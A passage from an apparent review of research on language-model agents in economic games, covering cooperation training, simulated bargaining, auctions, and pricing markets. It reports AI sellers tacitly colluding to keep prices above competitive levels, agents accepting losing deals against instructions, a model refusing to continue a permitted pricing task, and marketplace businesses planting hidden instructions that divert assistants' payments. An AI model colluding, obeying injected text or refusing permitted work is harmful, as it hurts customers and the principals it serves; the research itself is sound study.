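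The method is unreliable. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents. All three runs on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed text when the researchers used the same settings as for Qwen. Training also requires the other player's rewards, which a competitor is unlikely to share, although a developer could train with simulated partners and deploy the agent without them. The agents met new partners but always played the game they had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether reciprocity learned in splitting coins would carry over to negotiating a supply contract.

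### Ordinary post-training and cooperation

Most developers don't train their models on social dilemmas, but their usual post-training may affect cooperation anyway. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three published versions of each of seven small open models: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven dilemmas for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty.

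In the six games with a cooperative and an uncooperative option, seeing more history reduced cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the final training stage. Most of this effect therefore appeared before any reinforcement learning, when the models had only been trained to imitate examples. The further 3-point increase in the effect varied too much across the seven models to be sure of.

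The trained versions also cooperated less overall. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players pay to benefit others, the base models cooperated about 54% of the time with the longer history, compared with roughly 14% after fine-tuning and 10% after the final stage. But the base models' rate stayed between 53% and 54% regardless of how much a donation helped the recipient. That looks more like random choice than generosity, so post-training may have taught the models to respond to the payoffs as much as it made them selfish. The seventh game, the traveller's dilemma, was an exception to the overall pattern, because the trained versions made higher claims than the base models. In this game, two players do best jointly by both making high claims, but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other.

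Testing only single decisions would have wrongly suggested that the last stage of training improved cooperation. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player has to pay for something that benefits everyone. The final versions volunteered 3 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned ones when asked once, but 7 percentage points less often over 200 rounds. For all seven models, the final version volunteered less relative to the fine-tuned one over repeated rounds than in a single decision.

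Rewarding the final result also gives little information about what went right in a long interaction. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) trained models on games in which players have hidden roles and try to influence a vote. Rewarding only wins did not reliably make the models better. They improved when the researchers also rewarded them for reading the other players correctly and for influencing them, which amounts to directly training their model of the other players.

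Some skills from game training may also help models work together. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained models through self-play on a mix of cooperative and competitive games, and they then did better in systems where several agents work together on ordinary reasoning tasks. All the training games had two players. With more players, each player's partners are more varied and changeable, and it is harder to tell whose actions produced the result.

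## Simulated bargaining and auctions

Haggling over a price is one of the most common jobs for an economic agent, and researchers can simulate it easily. They give a seller agent a secret cost for an item and a buyer agent a secret value for it, then let the two exchange offers and messages. Because the researchers chose both numbers, they can calculate exactly what each side gained, which is rarely possible for a real sale.

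### Making a deal and dividing the gain

Take the desk from earlier, which costs its seller $300 and is worth $500 to a buyer, for a surplus of $200. At a price of $450, the seller gains $150, or 75% of the surplus, and the buyer gains $50. For a cost c, a value v and a price p,

seller's share = (p − c)/(v − c) and buyer's share = (v − p)/(v − c).

The price determines how the buyer and seller divide the surplus, but neither gets any of it unless they agree. Studies therefore report the *deal rate*, the proportion of negotiations that end in a sale, separately from each side's share. An agent that wins 75% of the surplus when it makes a sale, but does so in only half of its negotiations, earns 37.5% of the available surplus. That is less than the 50% earned by an agent that always agrees to an even split. If the desk is worth only $280 to the buyer, the right result is no deal, because any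 price would leave at least one side worse off.

A deal rate below 100% does not prove bad play, because even a perfectly rational seller loses some good deals. Suppose a seller whose desk cost $300 can name only one price and knows only that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $300 to $700. A price of p sells with probability (700 − p)/400, so the expected gain is (p − 300)(700 − p)/400, which is highest at $500. At that price, half of the possible buyers walk away, although they all value the desk at more than $300. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no trading rules can prevent such losses when costs and values are private, taking part is voluntary and nobody subsidises the trade.

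### Who wins when agents haggle

In April 2026, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues reported in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that OpenAI's o3 had won in bargaining among five models. Their paper matches the description of a Yale study in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 5, 2026), which named neither the models nor the winner. The article described the five models as leading, but they all date from 2025 and were no longer the leading ones by December.

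Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 items from Craigslist and Amazon. A deal could benefit both sides for 400 of the items but would hurt at least one side for the other 200. The seller posted a price, and the two then had up to ten rounds to negotiate. The agents made binding offers through a separate command, which distinguished them from prices mentioned in conversation.

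The table covers the 400 items on which both could gain. "Earned" is the share of the surplus multiplied by the deal rate.

| Model | Share as buyer (%) | Earned as buyer (%) | Share as seller (%) | Earned as seller (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 77.0 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 43.4 | 72.6 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 49.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 57.7 | 54.9 |
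| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 21.0 | 57.6 | 54.7 |

Despite bargaining greedily, o3 had the highest deal rate in both roles, at 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models. It then conceded quickly, giving up an average of 55% of the gap between its asking price and its cost each round. With a cost of $100, its asking prices would be roughly $304, $192 and $141, while a seller who opened at $200 and conceded at the same rate would next ask $145 and then $120. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model.

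Opening high and coming down in steps also lets a seller find out how much each buyer will pay. o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% from a copy of itself. Flash, as a buyer, raised its bids the fastest and ended with the smallest share. Conceding quickly did not get it more deals either, as it had the lowest deal rate, 86.4%.

With only five models, the study can't separate the effect of o3's opening prices from that of its other differences. All the agents' instructions also recommended aggressive openings and gradual concessions, so o3 may have won partly by following this advice more closely. Each seller's invented cost was 60% to 90% of the lowest price in the item's record, which also favoured sellers because they could profit even at a price that a buyer would see as a bargain. Still, two copies of DeepSeek V3 divided the surplus almost evenly, so these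 costs did not make a lopsided split inevitable.

The 200 items with no possible deal revealed a more serious weakness. The instructions forbade every agent to accept a loss, and most obeyed. But when o3 was the buyer, sellers agreed to sell below cost in 5.0% of these negotiations, compared with at most 0.4% for any other buyer. Against o3, the rate was 11.5% for GPT-4.1 and 9.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A firm that had tested either model only against less aggressive buyers would have concluded that it followed this instruction. Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes a similar failure by a buyer's agent, which had a $500 budget for an iPhone but agreed to pay $900 because the seller had come down from $1,000.

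Many entrants in the MIT-led competition designed ruthless agents, expecting them to do best, but warmer agents got better outcomes, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. This seems to contradict the Yale result, but the two findings are compatible if warmth is mainly a matter of tone, since an agent can ask for three times its cost in a friendly way. The competition also compared agents designed by different people, while the Yale researchers gave all five models the same instructions.

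Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small Qwen3 models to bargain. Imitating negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1 roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. Training them against GPT-4.1 with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described in the previous section, then raised the deal rate again but lost some of the extra surplus. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from accepting a loss. After the imitation stage, the models' shares varied less between cheap and expensive items, even against opponents they had not faced in training. This is a modest form of strategic generalisation, because the models faced new opponents in the same game.

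### GLEE and the comparison with people

A model's performance in one kind of bargain may not carry over to another. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, created a common framework for three games, each with two players who take turns:

- In *bargaining*, the players divide a sum of money, and each round of delay reduces what it is worth to them.
- In *negotiation*, a seller and a buyer haggle over the price of one product, as in the desk sale.
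- In *persuasion*, the price is fixed and only the seller knows whether the product is good. The seller sends a message and the buyer decides whether to buy. This repeats for 20 rounds with new products.

The researchers produced 1,320 versions by varying the stakes, the number of rounds, what the players know about each other and whether they can write freely. Thirteen models played more than 80,000 games.

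Every game has a score for efficiency and another for fairness. In bargaining, suppose the players agree in round t that the first player gets a fraction p of the money. With δ_A and δ_B as the fractions of value that survive each round of delay for the two players,

efficiency = δ_A^(t−1) × p + δ_B^(t−1) × (1 − p) and fairness = 1 − 4(p − ½)².

In bargaining, if the money loses 10% of its value each round for both players, a 70–30 split in round three has an efficiency of 0.81 and a fairness of 0.84. In negotiation, efficiency is 1 if the players trade when both can gain or don't trade when they can't both gain, and 0 otherwise. Fairness falls as the price moves away from the midpoint between the seller's and buyer's values. In persuasion, efficiency is the fraction of good products the buyer buys, and fairness is the fraction of bad ones the buyer refuses.

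The fairness score needs careful interpretation because a failed bargain or negotiation counts as perfectly fair. Two agents that never agreed would get the highest possible fairness score while gaining nothing for their principals.

Shapira and colleagues also had 3,405 people play against the models. The table shows each player's own gain relative to that of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is set at zero, after adjusting for the version of the game.

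| Game and role | People | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, moving first | +6.6 | +1.4 | −6.9 |
| Bargaining, moving second | −17.1 | +2.6 | −1.5 |
| Negotiation, selling | −26.6 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| Negotiation, buying | −14.5 | +5.3 | 0.0 |
| Persuasion, selling | +20.5 | +6.3 | −0.1 |
| Persuasion, buying | +54.8 | +28.3 | 0.0 |

People did better than every model in one bargaining role and worse than every model in the other. This difference may come from anchoring, the tendency to judge later offers by the first one. The correlation between the first offer and the model's final gain was 0.63 when a model made that offer to a person and 0.18 when a person made it to a model. People therefore gained when they made the first offer and lost out when the model did.

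People did far better than any model in the persuasion game, where a buyer gains only by buying good products and refusing bad ones, while a seller profits from every sale regardless of quality. This suggests that the models were poor at deciding when to believe a seller. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have done better against people in other tests. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built from business-school cases, includes 167 negotiation sessions at an elite business school and reports that leading agents now negotiate about as well as MBA students.

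GLEE also had no single model that was the best to hire against every opponent. In bargaining, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most when moving second. Mistral Large was the best model to play against it, but ranked only eleventh of the thirteen models when moving first against the whole field. A principal's choice of agent is therefore also strategic, because the best choice depends on which agent the other side uses.

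### What it is worth to know the other side

If the best agent depends on the opponent, an agent should do better by recognising its opponent and adjusting. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* by entering five agents in a public GLEE competition. The agents played 298,357 games over 15 days in August 2026. The researchers sorted opponents into seven overlapping types, such as collaborative, hardline and manipulative. Hardline was the most common type in both bargaining and negotiation, and 45% of opponents in negotiation were hardline.

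The experiments compared two policies that both knew the opponent's broad type, but only one also received details of how the interaction was unfolding. The experiments therefore measure the value of those details and do not test whether knowing the type is itself useful.

In a simulation with 18,000 test cases per game, the detail changed the chosen strategy in 11% of bargaining cases, 13% of negotiation cases and 64% of persuasion cases. Average payoffs, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 0.09 in bargaining, rose by 0.23 in negotiation and stayed the same in persuasion. Several persuasion strategies may have had similar payoffs, which would explain why changing strategy so often did not affect the average. Because the researchers wrote the simulation's equations by hand, it could reward only the kinds of adaptation they had thought of.

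Results from live games were inconclusive. The policy with more detail finished 2.5 percentile points higher in bargaining and 1.9 higher in negotiation, but 1.5 lower in persuasion. The bargaining figure comes from only 38 games, with a 95% interval from −13 to +19. One problem in persuasion was that the agent could choose a different strategy and still send the same message. After the researchers fixed this, the more detailed policy's advantage in persuasion was 7.3 points across 194 eligible games, with an interval from −0.4 to +15. These results are too imprecise to rule out either a useful gain or no gain. In the betting games described earlier, by contrast, a full description of the opponent's program clearly helped.

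A real agent would have to work out the other side's habits for itself. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, studied how well software can do this from a few games. The predictor learned from the 13 models in the GLEE tournament and was then tested on 91 agents that students had built at a hackathon. Given up to 16 complete games from each new agent, but not its instructions or code, the predictor had to predict whether the agent would accept an offer and what it would propose next.

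1. The software turns each decision into a row of a table, with columns for the current offer, earlier offers, the round and any public facts about the game.
2. It adds a numerical summary of the conversation so far.
3. A small language model reads the same conversation and considers what the agent will do. The software ignores its answer and records the internal numbers it computed on the way.
4. A prediction model designed for tables compares the new row with rows from the 13 known models and from the new agent's own games.

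This method predicted better than asking a large language model directly. With 16 example games, the internal numbers from step 3 cut the error in predicted bargaining offers by 14%. They also improved predictions of acceptance by about 4 points of AUC, the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one. The small model's internal numbers were much more useful than its stated answer, so a model can contain information about another agent's next move that its answers don't reflect. Akata and colleagues similarly found that models in repeated games predicted their partner's moves but did not act on the predictions.

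A buyer could use such predictions to choose the offer p with the highest expected gain, P(accept | p) × (v − p). If the desk's buyer expects a 30% chance of acceptance at $350 and an 80% chance at $400, the expected gains are 0.3 × $150 = $45 and 0.8 × $100 = $80. The study measured only the accuracy of the predictions, so nobody has yet shown that they raise earnings. The hackathon agents also had no reason to hide their habits, but a supplier who knows that the buyer's software learns from its concessions has good reason to make fewer.

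### When more information leads to fewer trades

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps agents to know the other side's exact cost or value. The study had ten recent models trade under fixed rules and changed only what the agents knew. With the least information, each agent knew only its own cost or value. With coarse information, it also learned something general about the others, such as their order from highest value to lowest. With full information, it saw every exact figure. In the main experiments, each model traded with copies of itself, and every agent had instructions to maximise its own gain.

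The largest losses came in a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer submits one bid and each seller submits one asking price, all at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Trading stops at the first pair that fails this test.

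The table shows the surplus realised as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

A made-up market shows how Claude Opus 5.5 and the other models could lose so much. The possible surplus in this market is $60 + $40 + $20 = $120.

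| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Bid and asking price, coarse | Bid and asking price, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $40 | $85, $52 | $75, $60 |
| $90 | $50 | $78, $60 | $62, $70 |
| $80 | $60 | $72, $68 | $58, $78 |

With coarse information, all three pairs trade. With full information, the second buyer sees that the second seller's cost is $50 and reasons that a bid of $62 still leaves that seller a profit. The seller sees that the buyer would pay up to $90 and reasons that $70 is a good price for the buyer. Both offers are reasonable, but the bid is below the asking price, so the auction stops after one trade and realises half of the surplus.

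The data fit this explanation well. Under full information, all ten models asked for more above their costs as sellers, and nine bid further below their values as buyers. The order of bids and asking prices barely worsened. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs the auction formed could still have produced more than 99% of the maximum surplus if they had all traded. Losses were also concentrated in markets where even the last worthwhile trade had a large surplus, so the two sides had the most to divide. In those markets, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades.

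This is the problem of several equilibria again. A buyer and a seller who know the exact figures still can't work out from them which of the possible prices to name, just as the buyer and seller of the desk couldn't work out from the rules how to split the surplus.

In a single-agent task, relevant information can't hurt a perfect decision-maker. Let u(a, θ) be the payoff from action a when some unknown fact is θ. Then

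E[max_a u(a, θ)] ≥ max_a E[u(a, θ)].

The left side is the agent's expected payoff when it learns θ before acting, and the right side is its expected payoff when it has to act before learning θ. A shop that sees the weather forecast before ordering umbrellas can always ignore it and place the order it would have placed anyway. More relevant facts usually help language models too, although too much detail can confuse them. In the auction, a buyer can ignore what it learns about the sellers' costs, but it can't stop the sellers from using what they learn about its value.

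One experiment nearly isolates the effect of this conflict. The researchers gave full information to a mediator tasked with maximizing total gain, and the two agents only had to accept or reject its proposal. The results were close to the best possible. When the agents negotiated directly over the same markets, they did better with coarse information than with full information. The exact figures therefore helped in finding good trades and did harm only when the agents also used them to compete.

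Finding good trades matters more as markets become more complicated. In another game, two agents swapped goods they valued differently. With two kinds of goods, copies of GPT-6 Sol realised 97.7% of the possible gains with coarse information and 90.8% with full information, when they more often made counteroffers that raised their own gain but reduced the total. With full information, the smaller GPT-6 Luna improved from 68.9% to 79.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6%, apparently because the exact figures helped them see good trades they had been missing. With ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models did better with full information, and GPT-6 Sol's result was nearly unchanged.

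In price bargaining with four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93% but made the division of surplus much less equal. Erdogan and colleagues score a division as 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)², where v is the buyer's value, c is the seller's cost and p is the price. An even split scores 1, and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0. GPT-5.1's average among completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about the score of a 94–6 split. With two messages, one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. GPT-5.1 sellers then received 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. This is close to the textbook equilibrium, in which the responder accepts anything better than nothing, so the low score reflects inequality more than poor reasoning.

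The auction result also holds when different models are paired. The researchers tried all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3, and full information lowered the surplus in every one, by 5 to 15 percentage points. But each auction had only one round, with no chance to revise a price. A market where traders could raise a failed bid might recover many of the lost sales.

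GLEE shows that bargainers do not always do better when they know less. In its price negotiations, which allowed up to ten rounds and free messages, the efficient outcome was 8 percentage points more likely when agents knew each other's values. These agents had several chances to correct an excessive demand, while agents in the auction had only one.

### Mistakes over many messages

A final price can hide mistakes that are obvious in the transcript. In one of the swaps, GPT-5.1 described its counteroffer as "more balanced", although the counteroffer raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. Its partner objected, and they agreed on something fairer. In another, GPT-5.1 said that no swap could benefit both sides, but Gemini disputed this and obtained the best swap available. An agent that trusted the other side's description would have done badly both times.

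Claude Sonnet 5 made a more basic error in price bargaining. In 8.9% of negotiations where it knew only its own figure, it tried to accept an offer worse than walking away. It never did so with full information, so it seems to have lost track of whether a deal was worth making when it couldn't see the other side's figure.

Longer simulations can also reveal whether an agent learns from earlier bargains. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each run an online business for a simulated year and buy stock from hundreds of suppliers programmed to follow fixed patterns of behaviour. The benchmark scores how much of the bargaining range a model keeps, and accepting the first quote earns 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 worst with 0.596, so every model gained by haggling, but none pushed suppliers down to their costs.

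The models did not get better at dealing with suppliers they already knew. For 16 of the 18, repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier cost more than they would have if the same prices had come in random order, so prices tended to rise over the year even though the models had every earlier deal to learn from. The toughest suppliers made up 11% of the honest ones but received 5% of the spending. This may simply be good sense, since a buyer with several suppliers can buy from the others instead.

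### Invented values, missing reputations and borrowed instructions

In most of these simulations, the prompt states exactly what the item is worth to the agent's principal. Few people could say to the nearest dollar what a desk is worth to them, and a buyer may change their mind on seeing it. A real agent has to find out what its principal wants first, so a model that scores 98% with exact values could still buy the wrong desk. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents swapped books for staff, found that what the agents didn't know about their principals did more damage than how they traded.

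The researchers also choose the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, which affects how important skill appears. At a price of $400, overpaying by 2% costs the desk's buyer $8, which is 4% of a $200 surplus but 40% of a $20 one. Results reported as a percentage of price are therefore hard to compare with results reported as a share of surplus. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations. The shop's margin might be only a few percent, so this could be a large share of it, even though 2% looks small beside the gaps in surplus share at Yale.

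Most bargaining simulations also end with the sale. o3's asking price of three times its cost did it no harm, because no buyer could remember the price and go elsewhere next time. The earlier field experiment on discounts showed that real customers remember. GLEE's persuasion game is a partial exception because its buyers see the seller's record over 20 rounds, but they can't switch to an honest competitor if that record is bad.

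Finally, the experimenter's instructions can affect the results more than the skill being tested. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) simulated supply-chain negotiations in which delay is costly, and varied how patient the prompt told each agent to be. These instructions accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided. Swapping which company's model was the seller changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. A principal that needs a quick deal can therefore still instruct its agent to bargain patiently. In the book swaps, by contrast, Anthropic found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The two experiments varied different instructions and different models, so a firm would need to test the model and prompt it plans to use, preferably against opponents as demanding as o3.

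## Simulated price competition and larger markets

Researchers have put language models into simulated markets and measured market-wide outcomes, such as the average price, the customers' total gain and how far a rise in demand spreads. They measure these because a seller's profit alone doesn't show whether its customers paid too much. If four shops all make good profits, they may have low costs, or they may all charge far more than competition would normally allow, and telling which requires looking at the whole market.

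### One seller, then two

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran the best-known of these experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026). They later co-wrote EconEvals, which includes a similar pricing test.

Customers in their market follow a formula that economists call logit demand. With two sellers, seller 1 sells

q_1 = 100 × A_1 / (A_1 + A_2 + 1), where A_i = e^(4(2 − p_i)),

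units in each period. One way to picture this is as 100 customers choosing between two products. A_i measures how attractive seller i's product is at price p_i, and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so seller 1's profit is (p_1 − 1)q_1.

| | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
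| Highest joint profit (monopoly) | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

Both sellers earn more when they both charge 1.92 than when they both charge 1.47. But like the lamp shops, each seller is tempted to undercut the other, because it would earn the most by cutting its price to 1.66 if its rival stayed at 1.92.

Before adding a rival, Fish and colleagues tested five models as the only seller, giving each model three runs of 300 periods. GPT-4 was the only model to find the most profitable price, and it did so in all three runs. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its runs. GPT-4's success depended partly on the notes it wrote itself about its plans and insights. In a follow-up, it found the most profitable price in all 12 runs with these notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after each period. The solo test makes it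 less likely that high prices in the next experiment came from a model that couldn't work out which prices are profitable.

Two copies of GPT-4 then competed for 300 periods. Each received both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes. Neither was told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer. They couldn't message each other, unlike the agents that agreed on prices by email in Vending-Bench Arena.

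The researchers used two prompts, with 21 runs for each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the second added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. With the second prompt, prices over the last 50 periods averaged 1.69, about halfway between the equilibrium and monopoly prices. With the first, prices were higher, sometimes above 1.92, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. Agents with either prompt answered "yes" every time when asked whether undercutting sells more, so the second prompt hadn't told them anything new.

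A third prompt told the agents to prefer profit sooner rather than later. In theory, impatient sellers should compete harder. But the average price was again 1.69, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as with the second prompt. Perhaps any mention of the future made the agents think about it more.

The effect persists in newer models. In February 2026, two copies of GPT-5.2 given the first prompt set an average price of 1.79. The paper describes this as about halfway to the monopoly price, but it is 71% of the way by the paper's own benchmarks. The median run, at 1.72, was closer to halfway.

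Wording had an even larger effect in auctions where two GPT-4 bidders competed for an item worth the same to both. In equilibrium, each bids the item's full value and earns nothing. Bidders told in their prompt that lower bids mean higher profits each earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6% for those told that higher bids win more often.

### Whether fear of a price war keeps prices high

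GPT-4's notes suggest that it kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of the 239 sentences in its plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. Since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences change its behaviour. They reset each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it set a price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039. When they inserted a plan to undercut instead, prices fell by 0.038, so erasing the other notes can't fully explain the changes.

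This is good evidence that fear of a price war contributes. The effect is small compared with the 0.22 by which prices exceeded the equilibrium even with the second prompt. However, this is the effect of a single sentence on a single price, and such effects could build up over many periods.

Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues define it broadly: algorithms collude if they learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being designed to. In the theory of repeated games, high prices last because sellers would punish a price cut severely enough to make it unprofitable. The agents responded only weakly to each other. With the first prompt, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller was associated with a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period.

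That response looks too weak to deter undercutting. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.66. If the other reacts as the paper's estimates imply, it eventually lowers its price by only about 0.05, and the undercutter earns about 39 per period instead of 33.8. A sudden deep cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the estimates suggest, but another experiment also suggests that undercutting is profitable. When an agent given the first prompt competed against one given the second, the latter charged less and earned more.

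The agents may therefore have kept prices high partly because they overestimated how strongly their rivals would retaliate. If so, an agent that predicted its rival's behavior more accurately would undercut it, at least until the rival learned to retaliate. Better strategic ability could then lower prices for customers.

### More sellers and mixed models

A market with two identical sellers favours high prices. A real market may have more sellers, and they may buy their software from different companies. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

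| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |

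The language model could not establish stable high prices with a Q-learning program, which uses an older method to learn from experience how profitable each price is. But a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The rise from two to three sellers may be partly arithmetic, since adding sellers in markets like these widens the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

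Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a four-seller version of the market that Fish and colleagues used. Each model's reasoning was set as low as possible, and each combination of sellers played 20 runs of 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee's profit index, like the price score in EconEvals, is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. A similar index for customers' gains is 0 at the monopoly level and 1 at the competitive level.

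| The four sellers | Average price | Profit index | Customer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

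The average price in the GPT market was well above the monopoly price, and profits were low because so many customers had stopped buying. Those customers were worse off than if the four sellers had formed a cartel. A study that reported only profits would have made the market look fiercely competitive.

The table also shows that four sellers are not always enough to bring prices down. The Claude market ended more than 40% above the competitive price, while the DeepSeek market ended about 13% above it, close to the 11% that Keppo and colleagues found with four agents from the same developer.

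Mixing models didn't reliably help customers either. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less profitable for sellers than unmixed ones. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both almost stopped changing their prices after about 30 periods. As a result, markets with Gemini tended to settle at a high price. The clearest exception was the market with one seller of each kind, where half the runs ended near the competitive price. But even this effect remained statistically significant on only one of two tests after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons.

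A model's profit depended heavily on which models it competed against. DeepSeek sellers had a profit index of 0.24 when competing only with each other and 0.87 when competing with Gemini. They charged slightly less than Gemini and took some of its customers, and Gemini seldom responded. After period 30, it cut its price only 22% of the time when a rival had newly undercut it. Gemini therefore kept prices high, while DeepSeek profited more from them. A competition authority that assumed the most profitable firm was keeping prices high would have wrongly blamed DeepSeek.

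*Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of firms that choose how much to produce. Models from different developers colluded about as much as identical models. According to Lee, telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

### Shopping among hundreds of businesses

All of these markets use a formula in place of customers. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), each customer and each business has an agent. The customers' agents search for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for an order. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

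Each customer wants certain items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that misses any of these is worth nothing, so

customer's gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 for a complete match and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal usually costs $12, a perfect match at $10 gives a gain of $14, while the same meal without the outdoor seating gives a loss of $10. Welfare is the sum of all customers' gains.

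When the marketplace gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. All the models did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the leading ones still beat a simple rule that picks the cheapest business with the right items and ignores the extras, so they had learned something useful by talking to the businesses.

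When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but this didn't improve its choices.

One likely cause is a strong preference for the first offer to arrive. Assistants accepted the first of three proposals 60% to 100% of the time across the models. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, although it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired a contractor (60% against 13% for the third proposal). Accepting the first offer is harmless if the others are no better, and the related test of search rankings used three identical businesses. But in a market full of such assistants, a restaurant would gain more from answering a second sooner than from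 cooking better food, and checking only whether each assistant completed its purchase would not reveal this.

The businesses could also try to manipulate the assistants by filling their descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and the hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

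These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the particular scores are out of date. The market was also less strategic than it looks, because the researchers generated the menu prices in advance and neither side learned from earlier sales. A real restaurant that noticed the assistants' habits would change its behaviour, probably by sending its offers faster.

### Experts whose work customers can't judge

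Few car owners can tell, even afterwards, whether their car needed the repair that the mechanic recommended. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated this kind of market with GPT-5.1 playing four experts and four customers.

Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert can tell which it is. A thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and fixes either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and fixes only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and staying at home is worth 1.6. The experts post a price for each treatment and the customers choose among them.

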